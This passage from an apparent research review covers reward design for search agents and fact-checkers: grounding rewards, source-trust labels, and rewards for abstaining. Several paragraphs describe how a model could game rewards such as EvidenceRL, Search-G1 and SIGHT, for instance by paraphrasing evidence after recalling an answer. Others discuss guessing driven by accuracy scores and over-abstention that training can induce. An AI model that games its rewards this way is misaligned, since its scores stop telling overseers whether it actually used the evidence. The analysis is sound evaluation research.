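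A second procedure is to replace the answer with a plausible alternative wherever it appears in the documents, then ask the question again. If the model gives the new answer, it has used the documents, whereas if it gives the original answer, it has probably recalled it. In training, the altered answer counts as correct.

Crude replacements can make this test misleading. Jeripity Venkata compares an earlier study that swapped names and left the rest of the passage alone with another that used fluent, newly written passages. Models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time with the swapped names, but followed the passage about 96% of the time when it was newly written. A passage with a swapped name may contradict itself, which a skeptical reader should notice. Training only on altered documents also rewards the model for believing whatever it reads.

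Deleting the evidence avoids the need for a convincing replacement. The experimenter removes the retrieved documents, keeps the question and the model's reasoning so far, and has the model answer again. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the documents. However, the model may already have copied the crucial fact into its reasoning, in which case the answer can stay the same even though it came from a document. The answer may also change just because the gap in the text confuses the model.

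### Search-G1

Search-G1 turns two of these procedures into a reward. Running the deletion test on every rollout that searched could require 16,000 extra answers every 25 updates, so Cheng and colleagues run the interventions on only 300 separate questions. They use the results to train two readouts, which are small classifiers that make predictions from the model's internal activity:

- The sufficiency readout, b, looks at the model's state after it has read the question and estimates the chance that it could answer closed-book.
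- The reliance readout, d, looks at the model's state when it gives its answer and estimates the chance that deleting the documents would change that answer.

The researchers retrain both readouts about every 25 updates because the model's knowledge and internal activity change. Without retraining, the sufficiency readout was no better than chance by update 150.

With the paper's coefficients, the reward is:

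invalid output: −0.1

wrong answer: 0.05

right answer after searching: 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b) − 0.02 if the model searched more than once

right answer without searching: 1 + 0.5 × b

The following values of b and d are made up, but they show what the formula favors:

| How the model got the right answer | b | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact, taken from a document after one search | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.486 |
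| Unknown fact, answered with little use of the documents after one search | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.054 |
| Unknown fact, answered without searching | 0.1 | n/a | 1.050 |
| Known fact, taken from a document after one search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.054 |
| Known fact, recalled after two searches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.986 |
| Known fact, answered without searching | 0.9 | n/a | 1.450 |

If the three rollouts on the unknown fact formed a group, a correctness reward would give each an advantage of zero. Search-G1 would give them +1.15, −0.57 and −0.59 (using the sample standard deviation, as the paper does), so training would favor the rollout that used the document. But when b is above about 0.55, answering directly from memory earns a higher reward than a single search, even if the answer depends completely on the documents.

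Cheng and colleagues compared the method with Search-R1, an established way of training search agents on correctness. Their version of Search-R1 also paid a fixed bonus of 0.5 for right answers without a search. For the fact-replacement test, they took right answers that followed a search, changed the answer in the documents, and counted how often the model still gave the original one. These are the results on Natural Questions:

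| | Search-R1, 3B | Search-G1, 3B | Search-R1, 7B | Search-G1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 35.2% | 45.3% | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| Original answer kept after replacement | 4.9% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Searches per question | 3.28 | 2.09 | 3.09 | 1.86 |

Search-G1 did better on every measure, but replacement rates were already low. By this test, ordinary search training rarely produced answers that ignored the documents.

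A second result in the paper is hard to reconcile with such low rates. On 1,024 questions from another set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers gave each answer 1 point for switching to the replacement fact, 0.6 for changing to something else and 0.3 for staying the same. The smaller Search-R1 model averaged 0.534, so at least 22% of its answers must have stayed the same, but the reported figure for the full set is 5.8%. The two methods rank in the same order in both results, but there is little reason to trust the exact rates.

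Human judgments give firmer support. Annotators read 180 correct answers that each of the smaller models gave after searching, and judged whether the retrieved documents supported them. The documents fully supported 73% of Search-G1's answers and 47% of Search-R1's, and failed to support 5% and 17%, respectively. But the gain in accuracy was mostly limited to Natural Questions, the dataset used for training. The smaller Search-G1 model beat Search-R1 by 10.1 points there and by less than 1 point on each of three other datasets.

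### Rewarding agreement with the evidence

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its written reasoning agrees with the evidence. A separate language model estimates whether one text entails (logically supports) or contradicts another. For each piece of evidence, the grounding score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. The reward uses the score furthest from zero, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This score has a weight of 2, while correctness and valid formatting each have a weight of 1.

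With these weights, a wrong answer can get a higher reward than a right one. If the evidence strongly supports the reasoning behind a wrong answer, with a score of +0.8, the total is 1 + 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8. A right answer with a score of −0.8 gets 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. This has some appeal, since a careful reader of misleading evidence will sometimes be wrong. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence is reliable, so the model is also rewarded for believing a bad source.

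EvidenceRL raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken diagnoses, from 37.0 to 54.5 on heart diagnoses from hospital records. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples reached 49.1. With EvidenceRL, the share of predictions that were both right and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. On bar exam questions, the share of an 8-billion-parameter model's right answers that the evidence supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. The gains in support are less impressive than they look, because Tamo and colleagues measured support with the same kind of score they had used as the reward.

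A model could game this reward by recalling an answer and then writing reasoning that paraphrases a matching sentence from the evidence. It would score high even though the evidence had no effect on the answer. The model could also exploit the rule that only the strongest score counts. If one document supports the reasoning at +0.9 and two contradict it at −0.8, the model gets +0.9, and the two contradicting documents don't lower its reward.

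Search-G1 is harder to game with a paraphrase, because deleting the documents wouldn't change a recalled answer. But a model could learn to recall answers when documents are present and to give up when they are missing. Deletion would then change the answer, and the reliance readout would learn to indicate heavy use of the evidence. Fact replacement would expose this behavior, which is a good reason to test with a different intervention from the one used in training. Neither reward discourages blanket trust, since a model that treats every document as true can earn both in full.

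A badly designed bonus can worsen the problem of answering from memory. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.1 to the reward for any search if the final answer is at least partly right, so a pointless search followed by recall scores higher than recall alone. It also adds 0.2 if the correct answer appears in the notes the model writes about its search results, even when its final answer is wrong. A model could get this second bonus by listing several remembered candidates in its notes.

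### Do search agents wait for good evidence?

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that examines each step of a search agent's work. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without examples in its prompt, with four agents trained by reinforcement learning. They removed questions the agents could answer without searching. A language model then labeled the steps of 28,493 attempts, following a scheme that human experts had developed on 190 of them. Evidence counted as good if it was clear and sufficient.

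The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. Some of this difference may arise because good evidence is easier to find for easier questions. The 31.6% may be so low because the labeling model judged whether the documents answered the agent's latest search query, which may not be enough to answer a question with several steps.

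Training made the agents less likely to answer too early and more likely to hold back too long:

| | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Gave no answer despite finding it | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained model with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained agents, overall | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

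Calibration error barely improved. Here it measures how far an agent departs from answering when, and only when, its evidence is good, rather than how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The trained agents answered less often whatever the quality of their evidence, so much of the fall in overconfidence seems to come from answering less overall. Search-R1 is the extreme case, with the fewest premature answers and by far the most missed opportunities to answer.

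SeekBench also measured what share of reasoning steps the retrieved documents supported. The untrained model with examples did best, at 27%, compared with 8% for Search-R1. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fails to develop reasoning grounded in evidence. The labeling rules may exaggerate the problem, because they count a step as unsupported if it only describes a plan and makes no factual claim. Among the steps where Search-R1 summarized what it had found, 63% were supported. It was also the best of the four trained agents at answering from evidence that other agents had collected.

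## Teaching the model to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones

A model that reads its documents still has to decide how much to believe them, and neither Search-G1 nor EvidenceRL teaches this. Training on misleading documents may not teach it either, because a model can do well on them by distrusting every document. If 80 out of 100 documents were false, for example, the model could score 80 out of 100 by calling them all false.

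### Training on misleading context alone

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a test from 1,000 questions, each in four versions. One version has no added context. The others add a note pointing to a plausible wrong answer, a similar note pointing to the right answer, or irrelevant text. The researchers trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. This isn't RLVR, but the choice of training questions raises the same problem. One model trained only on prompts with misleading notes, and another on all four kinds equally, a method called SCOPE. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B:

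| Training | No context | Misleading note | Correct note | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Misleading notes only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| All four kinds (SCOPE) | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

The two trained models resisted misleading notes about equally well, so a test using only such notes couldn't distinguish them. With correct notes, the model trained on misleading ones scored 14.5 points below its accuracy with no note, which was about 71%. Ignoring the notes would have left its accuracy roughly unchanged, so it seems to have learned to treat a note as evidence against the answer it recommends. That is a reasonable thing to learn from training data in which every note was wrong. The damage was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with correct notes fell from 98.1% to 95.4%.

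The same thing can happen in conversation. For *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. They built training pairs by comparing how many right answers alternative replies led to. Before training, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 61.5% of valid corrections. After training only on examples of resisting bad arguments, it accepted 13.7%. After balanced training on both resisting and accepting persuasion, it accepted 68.7%, and it kept 80.4% of its right answers when someone argued against them, up from 54.5% before training. Yet on a test that contained only misinformation, the resist-only model looked best, adopting 15.1% of the false claims, compared with 22.7% for the balanced model and 60.8% before training.

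Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 95.9% accuracy whether a smaller balanced model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to that answer and to the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This is a sensible way to judge an argument, but it ignores who is making it. The notes in the SCOPE experiment have a similar limitation, because the correct and misleading ones match in source and tone. A model can tell them apart only by checking them against its own knowledge and reasoning. On a subject it knows nothing about, it may have only the reliability of the source to judge by.

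Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method from *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), also relies on what the model already knows. The model answers each question with and without a retrieved document, and the method compares the rewards. If the answers from memory earn higher rewards, training makes them more probable even when the document is present. The method also reduces the penalty for answers from memory that earn lower rewards. On a test with misleading documents, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 37.3%. Ordinary GRPO with documents scored 19.7%, lower than the 25.8% the untrained model scored without documents. But falling back on memory helps only when the memory is right, and a trainer who uses this method deliberately strengthens parametric recall.

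Any such training should have to beat a simple warning in the prompt. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of models debated a question and then voted. When all of them had seen a false passage, a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning had no statistically clear effect when they had seen a true passage or none. A warning also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Sun and colleagues' misleading notes from 62.5% to 80.2%, almost matching SCOPE's 80.7%. However, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when the notes were correct.

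### The same side effect in people

Programs that teach people to spot misinformation can make them doubt true news as well. An earlier study found that people believed false tweets less after playing the Bad News Game, which demonstrates common manipulation techniques. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the study with 353 students and more true tweets. Belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. A signal detection analysis showed that players became more inclined to doubt a tweet, but no better at telling true from false. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* reports that players of the game became better at detecting fake news and more distrustful by about the same amount, and that their overall discernment did not improve significantly.

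In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people. In the United States, most of these reduced belief in both false and true claims. In Poland, most reduced belief in true claims, but only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant. Only the American fact-checks made people better at telling true claims from false ones, and all the American effects had disappeared a week later.

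Some of this distrust may come from the tests. Graham and colleagues showed people 24 false tweets and only 8 true ones, and *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, warns that an excess of false items can itself increase skepticism. It also cites a meta-analysis in which this kind of training improved discernment overall. There may be little room for improvement, since people already judge news fairly well when asked to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that they rated true news as much more accurate than false news and leaned slightly toward doubt.

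### TrustSwap

Fact-checking systems increasingly attach a reliability label to each source. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) introduces TrustSwap, a test of how models use these labels. The model gets a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its web domain and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It gives a verdict (supported, refuted, or not enough information) and a confidence, and says whether it needs to search for more evidence. The researchers then swap the HIGH and LOW labels, leave the text and domains unchanged, and ask again. They turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so any change in the output comes from the labels.

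In their view, labels should affect the confidence and the search request but never the verdict, which should depend only on the content of the evidence. They tested five models on 1,584 claims from three datasets, with two prompts. Confidence and search requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. For example, when the swap lowered trust, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO became 7.3 points less confident and asked for more evidence 6.7 points more often.

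But verdicts changed too. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed, among cases where the model's confidence was at least 70% before or after the swap. In the main setting, which used real-world claims and a neutral prompt, the flip rate ranged from 7.6% for the untrained 4B model to 20.3% for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checker trained by reinforcement learning. A prompt that told models not to let the labels change the verdict raised the flip rate in 14 of 15 comparisons. Most of the extra flips were abstentions, probably because the prompt also told models to ask for more evidence when only low-trust sources were available.

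The GRPO runs were short, with 25 updates on 311 claims. The reward covered the verdict, the format and the citation of evidence, and didn't depend on the labels. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model in the main setting:

| | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with label-swapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Flips to or from "not enough information" | 6.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
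| Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" | 4.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.1% | 64.2% |
| Share of all verdicts that were "not enough information" | 16.0% | 26.0% | 24.7% |

GRPO raised the flip rate in all six combinations of dataset and prompt. In the main setting, the whole increase came from abstentions, and outright reversals became rarer.

### Was the training pool to blame?

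The training pool could have taught the model to judge claims by their sources' labels. True and unsettled claims had only HIGH sources, so any claim with a LOW source was false. Su and colleagues list this correlation as a limitation and suggest training on data without it, but they don't isolate it as the cause.

Two of their results count against the idea that the model learned that LOW means false. If it had, lowering the labels should have turned more "supported" verdicts into "refuted" ones, yet reversals fell. The second comes from their proposed remedy, trust-swap augmentation, which trains on each claim twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped. The correct verdict is the same both times, so HIGH and LOW labels appear equally often with each verdict. The 8B model's flip rate nonetheless fell by only 0.36 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall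 of 2.21 to a rise of 1.33. Even a fall of 2.21 points would undo less than half of the increase GRPO caused.

A more likely explanation is that GRPO made the model abstain more in general. The share of "not enough information" verdicts rose from 16% to 26%, perhaps because the researchers resampled the training claims so that 30% had that answer. A model that is often close to abstaining will more easily switch to abstaining when a label changes. Training with different shares of "not enough information" claims would test this explanation.

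Label-swapped training worked somewhat better at 4B, where it cut the flip rate from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main setting. It helped significantly in four of the six settings without reducing accuracy, and also when the researchers removed the labels. The gain came from fewer abstention flips, while reversals stayed the same. Rewarding the model for giving the same verdict on both versions didn't reduce flips in the main setting, and neither did extra rewards for responding appropriately to trust labels. The extra rewards had looked promising in single-run pilot experiments, but the effect vanished over five runs, which is a good reason to distrust small gains from one run.

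### When a label should change the verdict

Su and colleagues keep labels out of the verdict because labels can be wrong or altered by an attacker, and because the model can already express doubt through its confidence and search request. They accept that other rules are defensible, such as abstaining when only weak sources are available, so they count reversals separately.

TrustSwap's rule is too strict as a general rule for calibrated skepticism. In the earlier example, support from the better source raised a claim's probability to 63%, and support from the worse one raised it only to 34%. If a fact-checker calls claims "supported" above 60%, the right label is "supported" when the sentence comes from the better source and "not enough information" when the same sentence comes from the worse one. Many of the abstentions that TrustSwap counts as flips could therefore be correct.

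A reversal can be correct when the HIGH and LOW labels are swapped. If a HIGH source supports a claim and a LOW source denies it, the swap should reverse the verdict. Su and colleagues reply that 74% of the trained 4B model's reversals occurred where there were no LOW sources, so the swap lowered all the HIGH sources together. But some of those cases may include MEDIUM sources, whose labels don't change. If a HIGH source supports the claim and a MEDIUM source denies it, the MEDIUM source has the better label after the swap, so a reversal could still be correct.

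One of TrustSwap's examples shows the difficulty. The claim was that people didn't practice social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. The evidence included a Facebook item saying that the church's pastor had referred to social distancing. When the item's label rose from LOW to HIGH, the model's verdict went from "supported" to "refuted". TrustSwap counts this as a failure, but "refuted" was the right answer, and greater trust in a source that contradicts a claim should reduce belief in the claim. The model's 95% confidence in both verdicts is hard to defend. Better evidence might justify moving from slightly in favor of the claim to slightly against it, but changing one label shouldn't move a model from near certainty that the claim is true to near certainty that it is false.

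Label-swapped training also makes the labels useless as evidence, since half of them are false. The models kept adjusting their confidence to the labels, but the reward didn't depend on confidence. If it had, training would have taught them to ignore the labels when setting their confidence too. Ignoring labels may be acceptable when an attacker can change them, but where labels are accurate, a model trained this way would miss useful evidence.

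### Advice from sources declared unreliable

TrustSwap shows that confidence moves in the right direction, but HIGH and LOW are too vague to show whether it moves by the right amount. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave models exact figures. It added a prediction to four-option questions and told the models that the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random.

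Bayes' theorem gives the correct response. If the suggested option is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is right, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives 3r/(1 − r), and the log-odds of the suggested option should shift by the logarithm of that number. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a shift of +1.6 takes a probability from 50% to about 83%.) A predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than chance and should have no effect, and a less accurate one should make its suggestion less likely. These are the average shifts on 200 questions for each of two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 2B:

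| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule the answer out | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Each model chose the suggested option about 49% of the time when the prompt left out the prediction. When told that the predictor was always wrong, Gemma chose that option 73% of the time and Qwen 79%. Qwen followed a very accurate source almost exactly as much as it should have, but it followed bad sources nearly as much. Gemma hardly distinguished between accurate and bad sources.

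Direct wording could move the models away from an answer. A statement that a professor thought the answer was not a particular option lowered that option's log-odds by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. So the difficulty seems to be in working out what a low accuracy implies. But even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the suggested answer's log-odds by about 0.44. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage weakened its influence but didn't eliminate it. Larger models may handle this better, but Guo and colleagues didn't test any.

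They also showed how training could produce such a habit. They trained a very small model on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one useless. The training rewarded the model for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source it came from, and penalized it for drifting from its starting point. In theory, this raises the log-odds of every hinted answer by the same amount, here 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After training, the model followed the useless source too, though it still followed the informative one more. The experiment does not show that Qwen or Gemma acquired blanket trust this way.

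### Building a set in which reliability matters

Training on both good and bad sources does not guarantee that a correctness reward will teach a model to tell them apart. Suppose a training set has 200 claims, half of them true, and each comes with a single source. The source is right 80% of the time for 100 of the claims and 60% of the time for the other 100. A model that always agrees with the source gets 140 right, while one that agrees only with the better sources and guesses on the rest gets about 130. When every source is better than chance and the model must answer true or false, always agreeing with the source earns the most reward.

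Reliability has to change the best answer for the reward to teach it, so the set needs sources that disagree and some that are usually wrong. These examples assume that half the claims are true and that sources make their mistakes independently:

| Sources supporting the claim | Sources denying it | Chance the claim is true | Habit that usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that are right 60% of the time | One that is right 80% of the time | 36% | Siding with the majority |
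| Two that are right 70% of the time | One that is right 80% of the time | 58% | Siding with the best source |
| One that is right 20% of the time | None | 20% | Believing every source |

The first row, for example, compares odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in favor with odds of 4 against. Each pattern should also appear with the supporting and denying sources swapped. Otherwise the model could learn that a certain combination of labels means "false", the kind of shortcut the TrustSwap training pool allowed.

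The answer key must give the true answer, even when the best source is wrong. In the first row, a model that correctly sides with the 80% source will lose the reward 36% of the time. If the trainer removes those cases as unfair, the source will be right in every remaining case and the model will learn to trust it completely. Low-rated sources must likewise be right as often as their ratings imply, or the model will learn to dismiss them. Labels such as HIGH and LOW don't specify a rate, so the trainer has to measure how often sources with each label are right, using claims whose truth is known independently of those sources.

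## Rewarding the model for declining to answer

Even a model that weighs its sources perfectly will sometimes face a close call. In the earlier example of two 60% sources supporting a claim and one 80% source denying it, "false" is the better answer but has only a 64% chance of being right. Often the most useful response is to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

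A correctness reward never makes abstaining worthwhile. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never scores worse and nearly always scores better. The trainer can include questions whose official answer is "not enough information", as TrustSwap does, but that doesn't help when a question has an answer the model doesn't know.

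### When an answer is worth the risk

The usual remedy is a three-way reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold:

| λ | Answer only above | Best answer 64% likely | Best answer 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Answer | Answer |
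| 1 | 50% | Answer | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | Abstain | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | Abstain | Abstain |

A trainer can get the same thresholds by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, where t is the threshold. GRPO computes the same advantages either way.

Suppose eight rollouts contain two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions. Under a correctness reward, the right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six rollouts get −0.58, so training discourages abstentions as much as errors. With λ = 1, right answers get +1.44, abstentions +0.16 and wrong answers −1.12. The five rollouts that gave an answer now average −0.10, so the update shifts the model toward abstaining. This shift is correct because only 40% of the model's answers were right and the threshold is 50%.

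### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently) to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. The paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

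Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare models on benchmarks that discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors. The researchers also prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer.

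They propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding a confidence threshold t to each question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may be best under some penalties and a bold one under others, but a single model can adapt to all of them if the question states the penalty. The researchers call this adaptation behavioral calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

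A follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how ranking models by accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first despite its higher error rate. With a note in the questions that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

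This example also weakens the claim that models keep guessing because of benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy, so a developer can reward abstention in training without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA with stated penalties. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. These are the average scores per question with a penalty of 1:

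| | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and the models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

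In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that models barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. They gave 11 leading models school mathematics, medical exam and graduate science questions, with penalties up to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different questions. A model may have some sign that it doesn't remember an obscure fact, whereas a flawed calculation can look just like a sound one.

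Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model that responds perfectly to stated penalties would still have to judge how much a mistake matters in an ordinary conversation.

### What ordinary training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One question says a drug is prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. The researchers made other questions by deleting everything from mathematics problems except the final question. Their main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. A small language model graded the responses, with 88% accuracy against human labels.

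Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. This is only indirect evidence about RLVR, because both learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Versions of Tulu 3 saved at successive stages of training provide more direct evidence. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the earlier stages, then worsened after RLVR.

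Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) call this kind of loss the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement fine-tuning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites their work as further evidence that reasoning models are worse at abstaining, and adds that these models often detect internally that a problem can't be solved but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' written reasoning, which expressed doubt before a definite answer. When they let one model reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. If models can already detect that a problem can't be solved, a trainer may need only to reward them for declining to answer it.

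Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the damage most clearly in *TruthRL*, where they trained the same models with GRPO under different rewards. When given retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 8.2% of factual questions before this training and 0.1% after training on correctness alone.

### What the remedies cost

TruthRL is the three-way reward with λ = 1. Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each of several penalties. GracefulRL, from Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, ranks outcomes in the same order but uses a different training objective, in which c is the value of abstaining. The table compares each method with training or instructions that gave the model no reason to abstain:

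| Method | Test | Wrong answers | Right answers | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B | Four factual datasets | 47.7% → 18.8% | 52.2% → 44.4% | 0.27 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, λ = 1, Qwen3.5-4B | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 11.4% → 6.3% | 88.6% → 87.6% | 0.19 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, λ = 10, Qwen3.5-4B | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 11.4% → 2.8% | 88.6% → 62.9% | 3.0 |
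| GracefulRL, c = 0.8, Qwen3-4B | Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 79.1% → 8.9% | Down 3.1 points | 0.04 |

The last column gives the break-even penalty. TruthRL, for example, is an improvement for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The column doesn't rank the methods, because a model that gets 79% of a test wrong can avoid many errors while giving up few right answers.

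Wei and colleagues also compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to write "I don't know" on training questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Without documents, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with R-Tuning declined 79% of questions and was right on 46% of those it answered. With TruthRL, the model declined 69% and was right on 59%. Since the R-Tuning model declined more questions but was less accurate on the rest, it must often have abstained on the wrong questions.

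The researchers tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never answered correctly, but the simple three-way reward generally worked better. One possible reason is that the model can still learn from such questions. Training on similar ones produced most of the gain in Yang and colleagues' closed-book experiment, and giving full reward for declining them removes the incentive to keep attempting them.

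The caution that models learned in TruthRL didn't fully carry over to harder questions. TruthRL trained them on one dataset and tested them on four. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four, Llama with documents got 15.0% of questions right and 15.9% wrong, which at λ = 1 scores slightly worse than declining every question.

### One penalty doesn't suit every use

The choice of penalty matters in Reinforced Hesitation. Compared with the λ = 1 model, the λ = 10 model loses about seven right answers for each additional error it avoids. That trade is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only five times as much. A tester can find mismatches between a model's training and its intended use by scoring it at several penalties. On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the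 penalty was 20, while the λ = 10 model still scored 0.56 at a penalty of 20.

With several models, a user can query the most cautious one first and move to a less cautious one after each abstention. On MATH, a chain of five models got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91.1% right but took about ten times as many queries. However, the full chain ends with a model that always guesses, so the chain's error rate was 10.0%, only slightly below the 11.4% from using that last model alone.

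A single model that adapts to the user's tolerance for risk would be more convenient than separate models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on randomly chosen penalties stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 points for the separate models. Arora and colleagues had more success with verbal instructions, which ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses. All their results for GracefulRL on mathematics come from single models trained on five such instructions.

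*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to estimate its chance of being right and to abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold set by the user. On hard mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model improved its ratio of right answers to hallucinations by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. However, this ratio doesn't penalize unnecessary abstention. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest gets a perfect ratio, so the result means little without knowing what share of questions the model answered.

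### When every rollout abstains

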